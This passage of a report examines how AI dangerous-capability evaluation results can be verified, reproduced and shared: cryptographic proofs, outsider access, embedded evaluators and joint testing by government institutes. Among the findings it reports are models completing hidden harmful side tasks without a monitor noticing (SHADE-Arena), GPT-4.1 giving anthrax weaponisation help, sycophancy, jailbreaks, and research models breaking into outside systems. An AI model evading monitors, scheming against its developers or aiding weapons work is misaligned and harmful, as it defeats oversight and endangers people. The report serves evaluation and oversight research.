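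Attestation is harder to use for some dangerous-capability tests. A tested a version of its model trained not to refuse, so the hash in the signed statement won't match the model that customers use. To link the two, the secure environment would also have to do the extra training and sign a statement that the tested version came from the released one. The prototype's design does this for compression, and Schnabl and colleagues think it could extend to further training. The environment also releases only one overall score, so nobody can regrade the answers unless the auditor arranges to keep a log.

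### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs or requiring trust in a hardware manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer first translates its model into a set of equations that describe every step of the calculation. It runs the test normally, then produces a proof for each output. The proof includes a hash of the weights, so readers can check that one fixed model produced all the outputs. The developer can publish the individual outputs, or use a further proof to reveal only the overall accuracy. Publishing the outputs takes less computation but would let a competitor train a model to imitate them.

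The obstacle has been the time a proof takes. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and a model takes one step for every token it writes. Later systems can handle far larger models.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per step | Yes |
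| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the figures for Sable and FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware and don't all prove the same thing, so the table is better evidence of progress than of which system is fastest.

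Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, which may be affordable for a question benchmark. Proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds on a single GPU. If A's model were about the size of the one Sable was timed on and each of its 290 attempts filled such a sequence, proving all of them would take about 32 hours and cost roughly $80 at the prices Solberg uses. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, and its verifier also has access to the prompt and the reply. It therefore suits open-weight models, whose tests outsiders can already rerun if they have the questions and enough computing power.

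Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most probable one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes at temperatures above zero, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as valid. Both limitations would matter for A's test, which used a temperature of 1 and would count a truncated answer as wrong. Solberg is describing a competing system, but he also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a protocol whose security a computer has checked.

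FlashProve's method of hiding the weights limits how many batches of proofs it can produce before it needs a new commitment to the model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes this limit by hiding the weights afresh in every proof. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model as large as Maverick.

These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, but companies normally run models with rounded decimals, so the developer proves a result for a slightly different model. On one collection of text, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on a mathematics test. Score differences that small would rarely affect a decision unless the score was close to a threshold.

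Results from agent tests are harder to prove. South and colleagues point out that a private proof for a coding benchmark would have to cover running the generated code as well as writing it. For a cyber test such as ExploitGym, the proof would also have to cover the software under attack.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method, in which the company running the model publishes a fingerprint of all the model's internal calculations, then reveals a randomly chosen part for checking. Creating the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, the checker sees some of the model's weights and could miss a small deviation in the parts that weren't revealed.

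Zero-knowledge proofs can also hide the questions, but readers learn almost nothing from a high score on a test that nobody has seen. South and colleagues suggest using a hash of the hidden questions to show that two models took the same test. Readers could then tell which model did better, though not what the test measured.

### What a verified score leaves open

South and colleagues warn that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Meta could have attached a valid proof to the 5% score from its cyber tests, but the score would still have come from weak elicitation. None of these methods shows that the elicitation was adequate or that the questions measure the intended danger. A reader who mistakes a verified score for a verified safety claim could be worse off than one who distrusts an ordinary system card.

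Developers can also choose which verified results to publish. A developer could run an attested test many times with different settings and report only the lowest score. Publishing every run in a public log would make this harder. But Schnabl and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover attacks that cut off communication, so a developer that controls the network might be able to stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log.

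A could also have its elicitation verified by running all of it in secure hardware. The signed record could show that A tried 12 prompts, chose the one that scored best on the tuning questions and used different questions for the final score. That would rule out false claims about how much effort A made. But it couldn't show that the model would still have scored below the 70% threshold with a thirteenth prompt. To investigate that, someone skilled in elicitation would need to read A's prompts and try better ones on the model.

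## What can outsiders rerun when access to the model is restricted?

An outsider needs access to Developer A's model to check the 62% result or try better prompts. Developers offer several kinds of access, and each lets an outsider rerun different tests. The table assumes the outsider already has the questions and A's record of its set-up.

| Access | What an outsider can rerun | What stays out of reach |
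|---|---|---|
| Public product | Tests of what an ordinary user gets | Runs that need a particular temperature, token limit or scaffold |
| Public API | Tests with safeguards on, in the outsider's own harness | Scores from runs without safeguards |
| API with safeguards relaxed | Tests that the developer ran with its classifiers off | Answers that the model itself has learned to refuse |
| Version trained not to refuse | Most tests of the model's full ability | Tests that involved further training |
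| Fine-tuning | Tests that involved further training, including attempts to remove refusals | Methods that need the model's internal calculations |
| Weights | Any test on that checkpoint, for as long as the outsider keeps the file | Results that relied on the developer's private scaffold |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access by how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers. The classifiers may be turned off, or the evaluator may use a version of the model trained not to refuse. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and some internal data, such as the probability of each token. White-box access adds the model's full internal calculations.

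More access to a model doesn't always make a result easier to reproduce. A got its 62% from a version trained not to refuse, so an outsider needs only black-box access to that version. White-box access to the public version would be a poor substitute. Other scores require grey-box access. For example, the original MMLU code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so outsiders can't reproduce its scores through an API that returns only text.

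### Checkpoints that change or disappear

Developer A tested a checkpoint from March and released another in May, so a different score from the May model wouldn't show that A had made a mistake. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give an outside auditor a checkpoint at least a week before release. This checkpoint should be extremely similar to the released model, though according to the paper this is difficult to verify.

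According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU code. Three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Over a longer period, though, the developer may change the model substantially while evaluators are still working. Evaluators could check for such changes by repeating a small part of the test on the final checkpoint.

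A hosted model can also change after release. A general name such as "gpt-4" may later point to a newer version, while a dated name such as "gpt-4-0613" is meant to identify one version. Once the developer retires that version, outsiders can only regrade any answers someone saved. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider continued access to superseded models important for independent replication.

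### Refusals and hidden reasoning

With safeguards on, A's model answered correctly in 32 of 290 attempts, or 11%. Suppose an outsider gets the same result through the public API and finds that the model refused 240 times. The model was right in 32 of the 50 attempts it answered, or 64%. An outsider who counted refusals as wrong answers would conclude that the model knows little virology.

If c is the number of correct answers, r the number of refusals and n the number of attempts, the score without refusals would lie between

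c/n and (c + r)/n,

assuming the safeguards affect only the refused attempts. Here the range is 11% to 94%, which is almost useless. For OpenAI's run of the VCT on Astra, which refused about 7% of the questions, the range was only 56% to 63%. The 64% isn't a safe estimate either, because the model probably refuses the most dangerous questions, and those may be harder or easier than the rest.

The model's written reasoning may show whether it declined to answer, held back or didn't know. Developers often hide this reasoning from ordinary users, so an outsider who sees only a vague answer may mistake a disguised refusal for inability.

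Outsiders may also be unable to finish a test. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how fast users can send requests may leave evaluators with too few attempts for a statistically significant result. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which draws on a review of seven companies' policies, notes that companies can restrict accounts and block certain requests. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions about viruses or software exploits looks much like an attacker, so a company might well suspend the account halfway through the test.

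### Cyber models for selected users

In 2026, these problems became especially serious for cyber results. Most outsiders can't run even a public benchmark on GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to vetted customers. Astra is more widely available, but it has stronger safeguards.

A customer who ran ExploitGym's public challenges on Astra could score far below OpenAI's 42.4% if safeguards stopped the model from writing attacks. That lower score would not be evidence against OpenAI's. The same applies to the ExploitGym score that Google measured for Carbon without guardrails. Only someone with access comparable to the developer's could check either score.

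The restrictions are reasonable, because a model that can write working attacks is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the more alarming a result is, the fewer people can usually check it. Holz makes a similar point in *Who checks what AI can do?* about incidents in which research models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for disclosing the incidents but says outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

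### Open-weight models

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the checkpoint can't change or disappear. That is why Batzner and colleagues could rerun Pythia. If Pythia had been a hosted model and its developer had since retired it, they could still have seen that HELM's stored answers were empty, but they couldn't have found out what the model would have written.

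Outsiders can also fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Two teams that do this separately will end up with slightly different models, so a team that wants others to reproduce its score should publish the modified weights or, if that is too dangerous, share the training method with vetted evaluators.

Even when a model's weights are public, the serving set-up varies between hosting companies, as Epoch AI found when it compared them. Outsiders can avoid this variation by running the model themselves, but the largest open models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators depend on a hosting company.

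### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

Competitors can give each other access that the public doesn't get. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used public APIs, and each relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests.

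The tests mostly concerned alignment, or how models tend to behave, rather than capability. Anthropic had one version of Claude hold long simulated conversations with each model and another version score the conversations. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, such as agreeing too readily with users.

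OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions. The models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario they matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On hallucination tests, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that the models could detect their own uncertainty, but their accuracy on the questions they answered was still low.

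Anthropic and OpenAI both warned against precise comparisons. Anthropic had built its text-only scaffold for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro because its tools didn't suit that model's API, and it had to leave out tests that require a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations that human testers had designed to trick OpenAI's models, so it could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

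One of Anthropic's tests came closer to measuring a dangerous capability. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to how well the models could work in its set-up, which discarded their hidden reasoning between turns. In a later OpenAI experiment on ARC-AGI-3, retaining reasoning and using compaction nearly tripled a model's score, which suggests that discarding reasoning can be a large handicap. Anyone judging o3's ability by the SHADE-Arena scores might therefore have badly underestimated it.

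In Anthropic's misuse tests, GPT-4.1 gave instructions for weaponising anthrax to a simulated user. The scores reflect how readily a model gives such help and how harmful Claude judges the answer to be. A biological capability evaluation would also need to establish whether the instructions were correct and whether a novice could follow them.

The exercise is good evidence that competitors can arrange access for each other and compare findings before publication. It also provided some replication, since OpenAI said Anthropic's results for o3 reinforced similar results of its own. But it is weak evidence that developers would share capability results. The models were already on sale, so the findings revealed no product plans, and each company ran its own tests, so it didn't have to share them. Results for an unreleased model, or a request to reproduce a private biology test, would be much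 more sensitive.

Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they require a lot of organisation and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would work better on a large scale, though hazardous questions can't be published. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standard scaffolding. The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange.

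### Why developers limit access

Charnock and colleagues describe several risks of giving evaluators more access. A malicious evaluator could carry out a cyberattack using a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. Token probabilities can reveal design details such as the model's size, and evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally pass technical knowledge from one to another. Managing these risks also takes staff time.

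The researchers think companies can probably control these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and on-site rooms for reading documents. Developers can also offer an API to the model's internals while keeping the weights on their own servers. These measures seem well suited to protecting trade secrets, but they are less reassuring for a model with Critical cyber capability, because one misused session could do damage before anyone closed the account.

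*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that if evaluators lack adequate privacy, their independence or results can be hard to trust. A developer that hosts the model may be able to see every question an evaluator sends, and could train on them or work out what the evaluator suspects.

The access outsiders need depends on their purpose. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. An outsider confirming a score needs nearly the access the developer had, while a virologist reviewing the questions may not need the model at all. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access may be appropriate when a model is far more capable than its predecessors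 or a release depends on the evaluation.

Regulators may be able to demand more access. According to Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules published by April would allow evaluations under the AI Act to use model weights, hosting infrastructure and any access the developer's own employees have.

### Conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies supported the idea of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, responded on September 18 with five conditions:

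1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process.
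4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The fifth condition would let an evaluator rerun an internal test on the original checkpoint, which would solve most of the problems of public access. Other outsiders still couldn't repeat the test and would have to trust the evaluator. The conditions on independence and publication are meant to justify that trust.

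The letter cites the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms and reports early adoption. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in general, including enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its conflict-of-interest rules don't cover recent employment at an AI company or pending job offers. The rules also require evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

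He also argues that AEF-1 can't prevent evaluators from softening their findings in the hope of being invited back. This is probably the hardest problem to fix, because a company that offers access voluntarily can stop offering it without giving a reason. His criticisms are about what the rules allow, and aren't evidence that any evaluator has softened a result.

Even full access doesn't guarantee useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the promised access produces them. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and learn little about a biology score if nobody kept the answers or recorded the checkpoint, while someone with only the stored answers and the marking scheme could check the grading in a day. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research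 says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. More access to the same narrow test doesn't remove that difficulty.

### What companies have done since September 2026

By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which would nearly meet the Forum's fifth condition. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, which seems to conflict with the condition against other significant business. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

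OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of the four organisations OpenAI chose. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as six weeks of on-site work.

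Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest example of what an outsider may now rerun. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that the team can query checkpoints from the middle of training and see relevant code, data and reasoning. This is a substantial improvement on testing only a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

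Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how redactions weaken its conclusions, so readers could know that information is missing even if they couldn't obtain it.

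thezvi welcomes the programme but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale makes the same criticism. She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

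OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The announced tasks don't include rerunning OpenAI's biology or cyber capability tests, so they won't provide an independent check on scores such as Astra's on ExploitGym.

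## Can a shared evaluator produce results that several parties accept?

One body could run the same test on several developers' models and let everyone else rely on its results, instead of every developer rerunning every important test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, already does the testing part. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

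In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

### What one method buys

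For these results, the same team built the network, ran both companies' models on it and decided what counted as a completed step. This rules out many of the reasons why two developers' scores can differ, but those reasons still apply when comparing Google's and OpenAI's separate ExploitGym scores.

Even a single evaluator doesn't always test every model the same way. In the April comparison, Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5 had five runs that long. The Institute discloses the difference, so readers can allow for it.

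The trade-off between comparing models and measuring their full capability is clearest in the AI Security Institute's separate set of shorter cyber tasks. To compare models over time, the Institute gives each one a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what the models can do. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that the Institute can't calculate a time horizon for them. A government tracking the speed of progress may prefer the limited runs, but a developer choosing safeguards needs to know what the model can do without the limit. One evaluator could supply both results if it had time to run the test both ways.

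A shared result also goes out of date as quickly as any other. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and by the following month the Institute had tested a newer checkpoint that performed better. Anyone who used the April result to make a decision about that checkpoint would have underestimated it, even though the product name hadn't changed.

### How little ten runs can separate

With only ten runs, each completion rate is very uncertain. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the reported counts assuming the runs are independent.

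| Model | Completed runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs and the older one finished 3 of 10, which on its own is weak evidence that the newer one is better. If the two were equally capable, nine successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the Institute would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 42 runs of 100 million tokens each would cost $21,000 per checkpoint, so time may be a bigger obstacle than price.

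Other results are further evidence that the improvement is real. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never finished it. Counting steps also uses more of the data than counting finished attacks. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. If neither model had ever finished the attack, the number of finished attacks would not show this difference.

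The two entries for GPT-5.5 differ by one success, which is enough to change its ranking. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 of 10, just behind Mythos Preview's 3 of 10. The Institute's later post gives 3 of 10, which ties the two models, and doesn't explain the change. The tie isn't good evidence of equal ability, because the true completion rates could differ by roughly 40 percentage points in either direction.

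Three genuine successes in ten runs are enough to show a developer or regulator that Mythos Preview can finish this attack. Ten failures would be much less conclusive, since a model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. A shared evaluator therefore needs far fewer runs to show that a model has an ability than to rule the ability out or rank two models.

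The simulated network has no active defenders, the model starts with access to it, and setting off a security alert carries no penalty. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Do different institutes get the same result?

For a result to be accepted in other countries, it also matters whether another institute would have got the same score. The group of government bodies now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three joint exercises relevant to this question.

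The first took place in October and November 2024, when the group was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test with some unanswerable questions). The SQuAD2.0 score is F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

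| Institute | GSM8K, first run | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | No change reported | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | No change reported | 82.7% |

Most of the gap on GSM8K came from faults in the test setups. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore even used the same examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on reasoning length and to how the software extracted the final answer. After they corrected these problems, the US and Singapore scores were 0.2 points apart.

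The institutes chose to write different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the UK and Singapore used basic ones. The 9.4-point gap between the US and the UK came from those choices, so debugging would not have removed it.

This exercise is encouraging for simple tests, because three government teams found the cause of a disagreement within weeks. But they met weekly and could read each other's logs. A developer that had seen only Singapore's first score would have had no reason to doubt it. The benchmarks were also easy and harmless, so the teams could share everything, which they couldn't readily do with a private biology test.

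The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with contributions from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

### Sharing the work in the third exercise

The Network published results from its third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests with two other members, the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in detail.

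This time the institutes mostly divided the tests instead of duplicating them. In the cyber part, the three members used a common set-up to test two open models on two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each member then changed different settings, and institutes in Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Part of the test software came from the US institute, which isn't on the list of participants.

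In the other part, Singapore tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak sensitive information. The other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results in their own languages. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

This division of labour is a practical form of reuse, since an institute analysed runs it hadn't paid for or carried out. It provides less evidence than the first exercise about whether institutes agree, because the institutes mostly measured different things.

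The two language models that acted as graders disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, usually because they were more lenient. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Institutes that want to pool results therefore need to settle such cases before grading starts.

Faults in a shared test affect everyone who relies on it. The models ran into problems with the virtual machines, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the cyber tasks they failed. The reported success rates may therefore be too low, although Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have found ways around these problems.

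The report contains a mistake that would matter to anyone reusing it. The statistical analysis found that higher temperatures reduced the success rate of model E and made no difference to model F. The list of key findings reverses the two models, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, repeats the error. Readers can notice the contradiction only because the report includes the underlying analysis, which shows that even a result produced jointly by nine participants needs a record that outsiders can check.

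The Network has since turned lessons from this work into its guidance for third-party evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance should make evaluations easier to compare, and members will work on agent tests next.

### Two plans for testing once

In February 2025, the company Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute announced a plan much closer to mutual acceptance. They would design tests together, and Scale would run them for developers of any size. Scale AI said that developers could test their models once and choose to share the results with a global network of institutes. The government would not have to pay to build its own laboratories.

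Scale compared the tests to college readiness exams. A student can send one exam score to several universities that each set their own admission standard, and developers and governments could likewise use the same score with different thresholds. But the tests in the announcement might cover subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and developers did not have to share their scores. A developer that could see its score before deciding whether to share it could withhold a worrying one.

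Both partners changed within months. The government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025) note in *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*. In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. Developers that compete with Meta would have reason to hesitate before giving Scale access to an unreleased model, even if Scale's tests were good.

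NIST, the US government's standards institute, began a different programme in July 2026, called AI Technology Evaluation, in which it runs the tests itself. A data provider supplies a private dataset and a task to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model. NIST scores every model with the same data and metrics, then publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Developers never receive the data, so they can't train on it.

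The design suits dangerous-capability testing in that it separates the people who write a test from the people whose models take it, and the evaluator has no competing model to sell. But the programme's current content does not suit that purpose. NIST's *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos as the first three uses, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially focus on models that process images as well as text. NIST's road map (2026) says the programme started with three tests and results from one model. The first phase will add only a very limited number of tests and models.

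Participation is voluntary. NIST warns against using a score on these tasks to expect similar scores on new tasks, and says that publishing a result isn't an endorsement. A developer could accept NIST's measurement but would still have to argue for any conclusion about safety.

### How other fields come to accept a result

Other testing fields faced the same problem long before AI. A food exporter doesn't want every importing country to repeat its laboratory tests, and an importer doesn't want to trust a laboratory it knows nothing about. The usual solution has three parts.

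The first is accreditation, in which an independent body examines a laboratory against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The standard covers the laboratory's staff competence, methods, equipment, records, uncertainty estimates and impartiality. The body accredits the laboratory only for particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water isn't automatically accredited to find bacteria in meat.

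The second is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. A common score is

E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²),

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are the 95% uncertainties of the two. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. A larger one means that the laboratory has made an error or is too confident in its result.

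The Network's GSM8K scores can illustrate the calculation. The US reported an uncertainty of 0.5 points and the UK 0.6. These match the standard errors for a test of GSM8K's size, 1,319 questions, so the 95% uncertainties are about twice as large. Singapore gave no uncertainty, but the same formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points for its first score. If the US score of 96.4% serves as the reference, Singapore's first score of 89.9% gives

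E = (89.9 − 96.4) / √(1.7² + 1.0²) ≈ −3.3,

a clear failure. Its corrected score gives about −0.1, which is satisfactory. The UK's 94.8% gives −1.0, right at the limit. That is a generous assessment of the UK, because all three institutes used the same questions and their scores should therefore agree more closely than these uncertainties imply. The US score isn't an established true value either, so the UK could be the one that was right.

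The third part is a recognition agreement. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect each other and agree to treat one another's accredited laboratories as equivalent. Governments have gone further for chemical safety. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a system that requires members to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and principles of good practice. Regulators share the data but still make their own decisions about the chemical.

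AI evaluation has parts of this system, mostly in voluntary or experimental form.

| Requirement | Other testing fields | Closest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed method | Detailed test standards | Public benchmarks, the Network's guidance, STREAM for reporting |
| Competent, impartial laboratory | Accreditation after outside inspection | AEF-1, which evaluators adopt and report on themselves |
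| Agreement on a common sample | Regular proficiency tests | The Network's 2024 exercise on Llama-3.1 |
| Acceptance elsewhere | Recognition agreements, the OECD system | Scale's plan for optional sharing |

Proficiency testing may be the easiest part to build. The organiser can send every evaluator an exact copy of an open-weight model, whereas in chemistry the organiser has to make sure that every bottle contains the same mixture. The organiser could also train a model to show an ability only when prompted well, then see which evaluators find it. This would test skill in elicitation, where evaluators are most likely to differ and a written record provides the least reassurance.

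Agreeing on methods is harder because AI capability tests can become outdated quickly. A test for lead in water can stay useful for decades, but the Institute's cyber tasks reached their limit within a few model generations. By the time many countries had approved a dangerous-capability test, the newest models might solve all of it. An agreement would probably have to cover how evaluators build, run and document tests, while allowing the tasks to change.

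### Evaluators that depend on developers

Accreditation would also have to address ties between evaluators and the companies they test. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, discloses several. According to NPR, METR acknowledges that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers because it works with unreleased models and gets free use of AI products. It takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees, but it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff.

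These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and AI evaluation, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. Excluding all of them would leave few people able to do the work. It seems more realistic to disclose ties, use several evaluators whose ties differ, and publish the evidence.

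An evaluator that wants good relations with every developer might be too lenient with all of them, which would affect a judgement that a model is safe more than a ranking of models. A financial tie to one developer, such as Accenture's business with Anthropic, is a greater problem for a ranking.

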